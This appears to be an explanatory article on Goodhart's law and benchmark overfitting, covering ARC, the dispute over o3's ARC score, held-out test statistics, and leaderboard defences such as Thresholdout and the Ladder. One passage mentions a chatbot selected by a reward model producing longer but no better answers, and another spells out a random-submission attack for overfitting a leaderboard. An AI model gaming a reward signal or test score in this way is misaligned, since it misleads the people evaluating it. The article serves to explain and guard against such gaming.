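# Goodhart's law and benchmark overfitting in models trained on very large numbers of task examples

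## Goodhart's law applied to test scores

Goodhart's law says that a statistical measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The idea comes from monetary economics, and critics of school examinations and university rankings adopted it early. In artificial intelligence, the measure is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers that gives each model a score. Few people care about the tasks for their own sake. They use the score to estimate an intended ability, such as skill at reasoning or knowledge of medicine, that nobody can observe directly.

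Developers have good reasons to want high scores, and one way to get them is to train a model on a very large number of tasks that resemble the benchmark's. This works even if no test answers leak into the training data. The score goes up whether the training improves the intended ability or only makes the model better at this kind of test.

### From the money supply to examinations

Charles Goodhart advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that the Bank asked him to find out whether the British demand for money was predictable. His results, published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on lending in 1971, since interest rates alone should then control money growth. Within a couple of years, broad money, which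 includes interest-bearing bank deposits, was growing far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the policy change itself, because banks now competed for deposits by offering better interest, and money flowed into the accounts that the Bank was counting. A narrower measure of money continued to behave as before. Looking at other countries, Goodhart noticed that the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the central bank's chosen indicator.

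Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Australia in 1975, in what he calls a "jocular footnote". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording: an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Most people now know the law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* places the sentence in a discussion of examination performance. Strathern complained that the more everyone expects an upper-second degree, the less it distinguishes between students. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's but also more absolute. A measure can lose only part of its value, and readers of test scores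 usually need to know how much has been lost.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell independently reached a similar conclusion, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) puts Campbell before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more the indicator will distort the process it monitors. One of his cases came from Texarkana, where private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on the children's gains on an achievement test. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. Nearly everyone thought this was scandalous, but people still disagreed about whether tutors should be allowed to drill children on similar questions from other tests. People now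 have the same disagreement about AI models, which practice on millions of questions rather than the few hundred the children perhaps had.

### Training sets and test sets

A machine-learning model gets its skills from examples, so its developer needs a way to tell learning from memorising. Developers usually do this by splitting the examples in two. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

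A developer training a model to add two-digit numbers might write out 1,000 sums with their answers, train the model on 900 of them (the training set) and keep back 100 (the test set, or held-out set) to use only for scoring. A model that only stored the 900 sums would get all of them right and fail on the other 100. This is the textbook form of overfitting, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe as memorising exact training examples instead of learning general patterns.

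If a copying mistake puts 20 of the test sums into the training set, the directory model scores 20 out of 100 but is no better at arithmetic than before. Researchers use the term "contamination" when test items, or close copies of them, have entered the training data.

In a third case, no test items leak. Suppose the training and test sums all happen to need no carrying, such as 23 + 45 and 61 + 17. A model can learn from the training sums to add each column separately, and it will score 100 out of 100 on the test, but it will answer 715 when given 47 + 38. It has overfitted to a feature that the training and test sums share, even though it has never seen a test item. Training on nine million more such sums would not fix this. Task-like data are examples that resemble a benchmark's tasks without copying its test items, and practice is any training on such data or on the benchmark's public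 tasks.

### What an ARC task looks like

This problem has been discussed most thoroughly in connection with the benchmark series ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to try to measure intelligence, understood as the efficient learning of new skills. The organisation ARC Prize now maintains the series and runs a yearly competition on it.

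In the first two versions each task is a small visual puzzle. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, at least two and typically three, in which some hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and a language model usually receives as digits. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and must build the whole output grid. It has two attempts. Here is an invented task in the same format, much easier than most real ones, with 0 for an empty cell:

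```
Pair 1           Pair 2           New grid
in      out      in      out      in       out
0 2 0   0 0 0    5 0 0   0 0 0    0 6 0 0   ?
0 0 0   0 0 0    0 0 3   0 0 0    0 0 0 4   ?
0 0 0   0 2 0    0 0 0   5 0 3    8 0 0 0   ?
```

Pair 1 fits at least two rules. The grid could be turned upside down, or every coloured cell could drop to the bottom of its column. Pair 2 rules out the first, because turning the grid upside down would have left the 3 in the middle row. So the cells drop, and the bottom row of the answer is 8 6 0 4, with empty rows above it.

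ARC is meant to test whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule from very few examples. Every task follows a different logic, and Chollet and colleagues describe the benchmark's defining characteristic as being that it is impossible to prepare for any one of them. But a model trained on 100,000 puzzles, several hundred of which involved falling cells, can get the grid above right by recognising a rule it already knows. It then gives the same answer and receives the same score as a model that worked the rule out.

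### A score as ability plus test-specific skill

A benchmark is valid, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), only as long as performance on it correlates with the capability it exists to detect. A very simple model shows how practice can weaken that correlation. Write a model's score as

S = A + T

where A is the intended ability and T is skill specific to the test. For ARC, T would include ease with grids written as digits, a stock of rules that puzzle-writers like to use, and anything the model remembers of actual test items.

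There is decent evidence that language models' test scores partly reflect something other than the ability being tested. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing models with obscure programming languages, gathers several such findings. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on GSM8k, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, with scores on GSM1k, a counterpart free of contamination, and found that some models did up to 8% better on the old set. Gupta and colleagues changed only the order of the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and accuracy fell by as much as 13%.

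Suppose that A and T vary independently across a group of models. Their variances then add up to the variance of S, the covariance of S with A is just the variance of A, and the correlation between score and ability comes to

corr(S, A) = sd(A) / √(sd(A)² + sd(T)²)

where sd is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models differ. Let ability have a standard deviation of 10 points and test-specific skill one of 3. The correlation is 10 / √109, or about 0.96, and the ranking by score is close to a ranking by ability. Now let some developers practise heavily for the test and others hardly at all, so that the standard deviation of T rises to 15. Nobody's ability has changed. The correlation falls to 10 / √325, about 0.55.

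If A and T both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models has the greater ability about 91% of the time before the practice and about 69% of the time after it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Unequal practice damages the ranking and the correlation here. If every model had gained exactly 20 points of T, both would have stayed the same. Every score would be 20 points too high, which would mislead anyone comparing the scores with last year's or with a human average, but not someone who only wants to know which model is best.

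Treating A and T as independent is convenient, but in practice they may well be correlated. If the standard deviations stay at 10 and 15, and the developers of the ablest models also practise hardest, so that A and T correlate at 0.5, the score correlates with ability at about 0.80. If the developers of weaker models practise hardest instead, so that A and T correlate at −0.5, the correlation between score and ability drops to about 0.19. All these numbers are illustrative. This statistical model also ignores the 100% ceiling on test scores and assumes that practice raises T without changing A, which is often false.

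### Four variants of the law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The variants call for different remedies. Their terms "goal" and "metric" correspond to A and S above. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that draws on their scheme for the evaluation of language models, does not claim that all the failures it collects have one settled cause.

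Regressional Goodhart follows from the S = A + T model. Picking the model with the highest score on a leaderboard unavoidably selects for high T as well as high ability. With standard deviations of 10 for A and 15 for T, if a model scores 36 points above the average, about 11 of those points come on average from ability and 25 from test-specific skill. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every measure short of an exact one has this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, with the advice to "just use Bayes". These claims are compatible, because the gap between score and ability is always there, but someone who knows how widely T varies can shrink each score towards the average by the right proportion, as in the example above. This correction is hard to make for benchmarks because outsiders seldom know how much each model has practised.

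The bell curves are also an optimistic assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the highest values of a measure in a model of the same form, where the measure equals a goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous values occasionally occur, the measure and the goal correlate negatively at the top. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that past that point, harder selection on the measure lowers the expected value of the goal. The equivalent on a leaderboard would be a field in which most models have practised a little and a handful have practised on a huge scale. The handful would take the top places, and among them a higher score can mean less ability.

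In extremal Goodhart, the relation between score and ability holds over the ordinary range but breaks outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its builders allowed for. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on five of them. Up to 95 points, more knowledge tends to bring a higher score. Beyond 95, a model can gain only by learning to reproduce the key's mistakes. A less obvious form matters more for heavy practice. A test's makers learn how scores relate to ability by observing people and models that have not prepared much. A model trained on a million similar puzzles lies far outside that range, and the relation may not hold there. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change in behaviour is sharp.

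Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a score without changing the ability it is meant to measure. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher's pupils take two tests with correlated results. If the teacher then trains them in general test-taking skills, the results will probably correlate less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long. A reward model, a program trained to predict how good an answer is, can learn to score longer answers higher, and a chatbot selected for high scores from it then produces longer answers that are no better. On ARC, the equivalent would be to generate 100,000 puzzles and train a model on them until it has learned most of the rules that puzzle-writers think of. Contamination is a cruder case, similar to another of Manheim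 and Garrabrant's examples, in which the teacher alters the grades.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The public wants to know which model reasons best, while a developer may want its model to rank first when a product launches. Such a developer can train twenty versions of a model and publish the best result, or commission training data in the style of a test it knows customers will look at. The Texarkana contractors are also examples, as is the story behind the cobra effect, in which the British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

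Training on masses of task examples always involves the causal variant to some degree, because it acts directly on T, whether or not it also changes A. At large scale it also involves the extremal variant, because it produces models unlike any that the test's makers used to check their assumptions. The regressional variant appears when someone ranks the resulting models by score, and it gets worse as the amount of practice varies more between models. The adversarial variant depends on motive, but mass practice can happen without one, since a developer that trains on most of the public internet will take in many benchmark-like puzzles regardless of its intentions. Fifteen points of T mislead someone interpreting the score just as much if the developer added them by accident.

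### What a rise in the score can mean

None of this makes a rising score suspect in itself. If a model scores 40 on a benchmark in spring and 60 in autumn, its ability may have grown by 20 points with no change in T, or T may have grown by 20 with no change in ability. Ability may even have grown by 30 while T fell by 10, for example because a new question layout made old habits useless. The two scores give only the sum of the changes in ability and T, so they aren't enough to work out each change separately.

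Practice can also raise A. Children learn algebra by doing exercises, and most of them can then solve equations that were not in the book. A model that has worked through many grid puzzles may similarly have learned to look for symmetry, to count, or to test a guess against every example before answering. These habits are useful well beyond ARC. The model may also have learned tricks that puzzle-writers often use, and how much it learned of each has to be determined case by case.

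*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds it unclear whether MMLU results reflect models that have really converged in capability or models optimised toward a common target. On ARC, Chollet and colleagues credit reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with genuine progress and some ability to adapt to tasks a little removed from what they know. They also conclude that models are now overfitting to the first two versions of ARC, but say they cannot determine whether this is accidental or intentional, or precisely how many points the overfitting adds to scores.

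## Deciding which ability a score should measure

Whether training on similar examples makes a score misleading depends on what the reader wants to conclude from it. Suppose a company trains a model on two million invoices, and the model then correctly reads 97% of 1,000 new ones from the same suppliers. An accountant with a pile of such invoices has good evidence that the model can do the job, and no reason to discount the score because of the training, since that is how the model learned to do it. An investor may take the same score as a sign that the model could soon handle any paperwork, including customs declarations. The training seriously weakens that conclusion, because the model may need two million customs declarations to learn to read those as well.

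The accountant claims that the system does tasks of this kind, while the investor claims that it adapts to tasks nobody prepared it for, so they draw the line between ability (A) and test-specific skill (T) in S = A + T differently. The accountant counts knowing where each supplier prints the tax number as ability, but the investor counts it only as skill at this test. ARC's makers want evidence about unfamiliar problems, so they count knowing puzzle-writers' favourite rules as part of T, though someone who only wanted more such puzzles solved could count it as ability.

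The accountant's claim can also be wrong, since the test invoices may have leaked into the training data or may differ from the accountant's own. Heavy practice alone doesn't weaken that claim, but it does weaken the investor's claim that the model is good at adapting, even if no test data leaked. The model might still adapt well, but the score is no longer much evidence of that.

### Why skill can be bought

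In the 2019 paper that introduced ARC, Chollet argued that AI researchers had been measuring the wrong thing, and chess was one of his main examples. Hackett recalls in *The biggest mistake in AI research* that in 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon thought whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect. They had reason to think so, because evolution did not prepare people for chess. A person has to learn it with general abilities such as memory and planning, and a strong player probably has plenty of both. But an engineer who knows in advance that the task will be chess can do without these abilities by turning the board into an array of numbers, writing in the rules and letting the machine search through millions of positions. The resulting program beats every human player but can only play chess.

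Chollet then extended the argument from chess to any task that developers know about beforehand. They can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data, which Chollet calls "priors" and "experience" respectively. With unlimited amounts of either, as ARC Prize puts it, developers can "buy" skill, and this masks the system's own power to generalise. Two systems may then have the same score even though one needed ten examples and the other ten million. Evaluating the systems, and not only their developers' effort, requires taking this difference into account.

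Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, relative to priors, experience and how difficult the generalisation is. The formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures how much information something contains by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without its weights and averages, the credit that a system earns for a task is

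credit = skill × GD / (P + E)

P is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and E is how much relevant information it took in while learning. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is roughly the share of the solution that the system could not get from either source and had to work out. The full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task. The first starts with a tenth of the solution, takes four tenths from examples and works out the remaining half, so the formula multiplies its skill by 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. The second has practised on thousands of similar tasks. It starts with nine tenths of the solution, takes a twentieth from the examples and works out the last twentieth, so the formula multiplies its skill by 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. Practice lowers the multiplier both by making the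 denominator larger and by leaving less for the system to work out. Counting the practice as priors or as experience makes little difference, because the formula adds the two.

Nobody can score a real model this way, because no general procedure finds the length of the shortest program, and comparing the resources of very different systems is hard even informally. Hackett points out that, for this reason, the ARC Prize leaderboards of 2024 and 2025 recorded only skill. Chollet addressed the problem by designing ARC to control priors and experience. Its tasks assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple topology and counting, which children acquire before about the age of four. Each task includes only a handful of examples, which limits experience. If developers also cannot tell which tasks are coming, they should be unable to raise the score by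 preparing for those tasks, and skill alone can then serve as evidence of efficiency.

One can accept this argument without accepting Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's proposal, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to such efficiency, but agrees that it is one manifestation of intelligence. Whether or not adaptation is the whole of intelligence, someone who wants to know whether a system adapts needs to know what it started with.

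### New to the system, or new to its builders

Chollet also distinguished four degrees of generalisation. The lowest is none at all, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by looking up every possible position. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, given plenty of examples from the same source. The invoice reader does this, as does a program that tells photographs of cats from those of dogs. Broad generalisation means coping with a wide category of tasks, including situations the builders did not foresee, without further human help. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would qualify. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and the only known examples are living things, above all people.

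The accountant needs local generalisation, and the investor hopes for something broader. An ordinary held-out set does not distinguish these abilities very well, because a task can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. For example, a developer might read ARC's 400 public training tasks, notice that symmetry comes up often and write a routine for completing symmetrical patterns. If the system then solves a hidden task that involves completing such a pattern, it has generalised in the usual sense, which Chollet calls system-centric, because it had never seen that task. But the developer had anticipated this kind of task and deserves much of the credit for the solution.

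This is roughly what happened in the first ARC competition, in 2020. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the winning program as a brute-force search over a library of handwritten operations. It solved about 20% of the hidden tasks, but nobody thought it was learning to reason.

Chollet therefore asked for what he called developer-aware generalisation, in which the task is new to both the system and its developers. ARC Prize's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) includes this condition, referring to problems that a system's creators "did not anticipate". Evolution similarly equipped people to deal with many problems that neither they nor their ancestors had met.

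Hackett thinks the idea is broadly right but impossible to carry out. Unlike evolution, developers can guess a type of task and generate examples of it, and they have then in effect encountered it. Language models make this worse, since a model trained on a lot of text about IQ tests can make its own predictions about what a puzzle test will contain. If benchmark makers reveal nothing about the tasks, no developer can reasonably build a system to attempt them, but if they reveal enough to build for, developers can guess the rest. Hackett sees "no principled way" to separate information that is safe to reveal from information that isn't.

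Hackett is probably right that there is no sharp boundary, but some tests are still easier for developers to guess than others. The more the tasks would have surprised the developers, the more a score supports the claim that the model can adapt. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing what the developers did beforehand. In December 2024, a great many people tried to interpret it without that knowledge.

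### The dispute over o3

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3, and ARC Prize published o3's results on the first version of ARC. The main test used the semi-private set, 100 held-out tasks that ARC Prize shows only to models it reaches through a company's interface. Earlier OpenAI models had improved from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% when it sampled six answers per task and 87.5% when it sampled 1,024, which used about 172 times as much computing power.

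It was also expensive. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that the smaller run cost $200 per task and the larger run $20,000. ARC Prize has since revised its figures to about $26 and $4,560, using the prices of a later model. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve a task.

ARC Prize called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" and said the model could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. As evidence, it pointed out that making older models larger had barely changed their ARC scores, so more stored knowledge did not seem to be enough. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of reasoning while it worked on a task, and so combined existing knowledge into a new solution. ARC Prize did not consider o3 an AGI, however, and noted that it still failed some very easy puzzles.

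In the same announcement, ARC Prize briefly noted that OpenAI said it had trained the tested model on 300 of the 400 tasks in the public training set. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much of the score was due to the training.

Some people online accused OpenAI of cheating by training o3 on ARC's public training set. Others answered that a public training set exists to be trained on, and that OpenAI had not even used all of it. They were clearly right about the rules. Chollet and colleagues describe the public training tasks as a way to expose test-takers to all the Core Knowledge that the other tasks require. An OpenAI employee added that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had not tuned the final model further for ARC. One of the accusers withdrew the word "cheating"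 but still objected that most of the language models on the same chart had received no such training, so the scores did not mean the same thing.

This second objection is much better than the first, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar one in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*. Marcus accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules, but he objected that many viewers of OpenAI's presentation thought o3 had taken it after seeing only a few sample items, as a person could, without practicing on hundreds of puzzles first. He also quoted Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that a model near human level would no longer need training on the particular task.

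How much o3's training on ARC tasks matters therefore depends on what it is compared with. The training gave o3 an advantage of unknown size over people and over models with no ARC training. It gave no such advantage over the entries in ARC Prize's own competition, because their developers also trained them on ARC tasks, often much more heavily. However, o3 used far more computing power than the competition allowed. The claim that o3 can solve most puzzles of this type with a lot of computing power holds despite all of the criticism.

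o3's score of 75.7% was also not in itself proof of adaptation. In the same announcement, ARC Prize mentioned that a large ensemble of competition entries, all using little compute, could now reach 81% on the private set. These programs were built for ARC, and nobody suggested that combining them had produced a general reasoner. o3 was more interesting because OpenAI had built it for general use. That is a good reason to take its result seriously, but it comes from knowing how OpenAI made the system, not from the score.

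It would have helped a great deal if OpenAI had trained the same model without the 300 tasks and run it with the same computing power, but OpenAI did not do this. Marcus reports that Chollet publicly agreed this experiment would have been the best thing to do.

### What the released model showed

The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 had no direct training on ARC, and it scored much lower than the earlier model, now known as o3-preview. At first sight, this looked like the missing experiment. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the released model's results, shown here with those for o3-preview.

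| Model | Setting | Score on the semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | medium reasoning effort | 53% |

At medium effort the released model answered only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the model would have scored 60%, more than 15 points below the lower of the two preview scores. At high effort it answered 37 tasks and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using this figure because answers to the easier tasks tended to arrive first.

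The 300 practice tasks may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview and the released version were different models, and training data was only one of the differences. The preview could use more computing power for each answer. The released model also accepts images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Any of these differences could have changed the score. ARC's public tasks are also widely available online, and ARC Prize thought the released model had likely had some indirect exposure to them. The gap could mean that ARC training helped a lot, but it is almost as consistent with ARC training helping very little and computing power accounting for the rest.

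The released model had no direct ARC training, yet it solved about half of the tasks, ten times GPT-4o's share. This makes it hard to defend the more extreme version of the first view, that the December result came entirely from training on 300 puzzles.

### Studying for the test

The argument about o3 reflects a more general disagreement about practising for tests. People who defend practice usually start by comparing it to studying for exams. A medical student may work through thousands of past questions before a licensing exam, and nobody thinks this makes the licence less meaningful. Examiners want students to prepare, because preparing for a good medical exam mostly means learning medicine. Defenders also argue that no human comes to ARC unprepared. An adult has spent decades looking at objects and has probably done a few puzzle books, whereas a language model has to read the grids as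 rows of digits. To these defenders, a few hundred worked examples seem like a modest way to make up the difference.

Defenders can also point to what models have achieved through practice. ARC Prize itself says in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning models can automate any domain where the underlying model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Programming is the leading case. Companies spent heavily on training environments for it, and the resulting models write software that people use. Customers have no reason to object that the model practised. Almost every advance in machine learning also involves new data, so a rule that discounted every score achieved with relevant training would discount nearly all scores.

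Those who discount scores gained through practice reply that exams work because students have limits. A student has a few years and an ordinary memory, so learning medicine is easier than memorising an answer to everything an examiner might ask. A developer, however, can have a model generate and check millions of its own practice tasks. ARC Prize argues that once training covers a type of task densely enough, it can largely or entirely remove the need to adapt during the test. A high score may then not show that the model can adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

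In 2024, before o3 appeared, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a related worry about two methods in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. One had GPT-4o write about 5,000 candidate programs for each puzzle, and the other trained a model on large numbers of variations of the public tasks. She thought either might reach the target score without the capacity for abstraction that the score was meant to measure. A good human chess player searches very little because understanding the position makes most of the search unnecessary. Hackett, more bluntly, suggests that the $456,000 retail price of o3's larger run could be read as the cost of buying first place.

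The best argument on this side came from the critic who had withdrawn the charge of cheating. People, rather than the model, noticed that it was bad at grid puzzles, collected the tasks and ran the training. A medical student who meets a new disease, by contrast, can read about it that evening. If a job keeps producing unfamiliar problems, each about as hard to pick up as ARC, a system that needs its developers to step in every time cannot do that job alone.

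Both sides have a point, partly because they have different amounts of practice in mind. Three hundred tasks are similar to a student's stack of past exam papers, and it seems reasonable to treat them as instruction in the format and basic concepts, though this is a guess without the missing experiment. That seems less reasonable for a few million generated tasks. Training on them may still have produced a very useful system, and the objection is only to taking its score as evidence that it will manage without such training next time.

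### What to settle before testing

An evaluator has to decide who will prepare the system for its work. If a developer or buyer will be able to train it on each new type of task, the evaluator should allow similar training before the test and take care that the test tasks resemble the real ones. If the system will have to handle new tasks by itself, the evaluator needs test tasks that the developer would not have guessed, a limit on preparation, and an honest account from the developer of what preparation was done.

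Evaluators should decide which ability a score will measure before anyone sees the results. The argument over o3's score of 75.7% began afterwards, when some people already wanted it to be a breakthrough and others already wanted it to be a trick. By then, nobody outside OpenAI could run the test that might have changed their minds. For any proposed use of a score, the evaluator can ask whether somebody will train the system before it meets a type of task that was not in the test, or whether it must work out what to do from the few examples it has.

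## What a held-out test set can and cannot show

If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks that it never trained on, its score estimates the share it would solve of all the tasks that the same writers might have produced in the same way. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 Ohio voters is good evidence of how Ohio will vote, within a few points, but weak evidence of how Texas will. Statisticians call the larger pool of possible tasks a distribution. Test tasks are in-distribution if they come from the same source and mix of tasks as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. An ordinary held-out set is in-distribution because it comes from the same collection of examples as the training set, so the score is an estimate only for more tasks of that sort. The model may also do well on other tasks, but showing that takes separate evidence.

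### The margin of error

Even the narrow estimate is approximate, because the model may have been lucky with the tasks it got. Suppose a model can solve a fraction p of the distribution and takes a test of n tasks picked at random. Its score will vary from one such test to the next, and the standard deviation of that variation, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that solves half of the tasks on a 120-task test, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120), or about 4.6 percentage points. Scores land within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time, so a score of 50% on this test has a margin of roughly 9 points either way, and the true rate could well be 42% or 58%.

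Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the 95% margin of error. At a score of 50%, the margin is about 10 points with 100 tasks and 1 point with 10,000. When o3-preview scored 75.7% on ARC's 100 semi-private tasks, the margin was about 8 points. It would have been the same at that score if OpenAI had never trained the model on ARC puzzles.

Comparisons are more precise when both models take the same tasks. Suppose one model solves 60 of 120 tasks and another solves 68. If they took separate tests, the gap of 6.7 points would have a standard error of 6.4 points and could easily be luck. Now suppose they took the same test, and both solved 54 tasks and both failed 46. Of the other 20 tasks, the second model solved 14 and the first solved 6. Only those 20 tasks affect the comparison, and the standard error falls to 3.7 points. The gap is still slightly too small to rule out chance at the usual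 95% level.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) ran a paired test of this sort on the ten leading submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Even with 8,400 test items, only two of the other nine submissions differed significantly from the leader after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### The best of many entries

A leaderboard usually shows the best of many scores, which is a different thing from one score picked at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far luck can carry any of them. The chance that one system's score on n random tasks misses its true rate by more than e is at most 2·exp(−2e²n). With k systems, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to d, the chance of error that one is willing to accept, and solving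 for e gives

e = √(ln(2k/d) / (2n))

The table gives this margin for a 5% chance of error.

| Systems tested | 100 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 23.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 29.6 points | 3.0 points |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case guarantee, so the margins for a single system are wider than those in the last section. The number of tasks affects the margins far more than the number of systems does. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand items, which leaves little cause for concern as long as nobody used the test to help choose the systems.

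Suppose 1,000 teams each test a system on a held-out set of 100 tasks. Each system has a true success rate of 20%, and the systems succeed and fail independently of one another. The scores will average 20%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Any one system has about one chance in 640 of reaching 33%, but the best of the 1,000 scores will typically be 33% or 34%. The winning team will probably believe its system is better than the others, but the organisers should expect it to solve about 20 of 100 new tasks.

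Teams copy each other's methods, and their systems fail on many of the same tasks, so luck raises the best score less among 1,000 real entries than it would among 1,000 independent ones.

### Learning from the leaderboard

Contestants also rarely choose their systems in advance. They submit one, look at the score, change something and submit again. This weakens the guarantee because earlier test scores now influence which systems get tested. On a test of 100 tasks there are 101 possible scores, and a contestant might respond to each with a different next entry. After ten rounds there are 101¹⁰ possible histories. A safe bound has to cover every system the contestant might have submitted in any of them, not just the ten actual submissions. The logarithm in the formula then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas it hardly grows when the systems are fixed in advance.

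Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits this. In a contest with yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits many lists of random answers and keeps those that score above 50%. Each does only slightly better than chance, but the small advantages add up when the attacker takes a majority vote among them on every question. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, the combined list should score about 61%, an 11-point gain over chance, whereas the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 systems fixed in advance would have been under 4 points. The attacker has learned nothing about the subject of the contest and would score 50% on any new questions.

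Analysts can overfit a held-out set by accident, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label decided by a coin flip, and put half in a training set and half in a held-out set. Their simulated analyst took the seemingly sensible precaution of keeping only variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy could be no better than 50%.

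### Rationing the feedback

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout, which the analyst can access only through a program called Thresholdout. For each score the analyst requests, the program calculates it on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training score, and the analyst learns only that the held-out score is close to it. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the program returns no more scores.

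The program also adds noise to the threshold. The technique comes from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group (here, the test items) while revealing very little about any one member. If no answer depends much on any single item, an analyst cannot tailor a system to the items. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that not too many exceed the threshold. In the coin-flip experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When the researchers made 20 of the 10,000 variables truly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

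Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits contests. It shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by some minimum step, and otherwise it repeats the old score. Suppose the step is 5 points and a team's best score is 40%. If its next three entries score 43%, 38% and 46%, the leaderboard shows 40%, 40% and 45%. The 46% appears as 45% because the Ladder also rounds new scores to the nearest step. This hides the small accidental gains that the attack needs. A team can also climb by 5 points at most 20 times, however often it submits, so the bound has to cover far fewer histories.

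Up to constant factors, the Ladder's error is at most (ln k / n)^(1/3) after k entries, whereas an attacker can push the error of an ordinary leaderboard to √(k/n). The Ladder's bound applies only to the best score so far, not to every entry's score, but that is enough for a leaderboard. Blum and Hardt also made a version that automatically sets the step to about one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best. When they ran 1,785 real submissions to the photo contest through it, they got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but not how well it prevents overfitting, because there was little overfitting in this contest.

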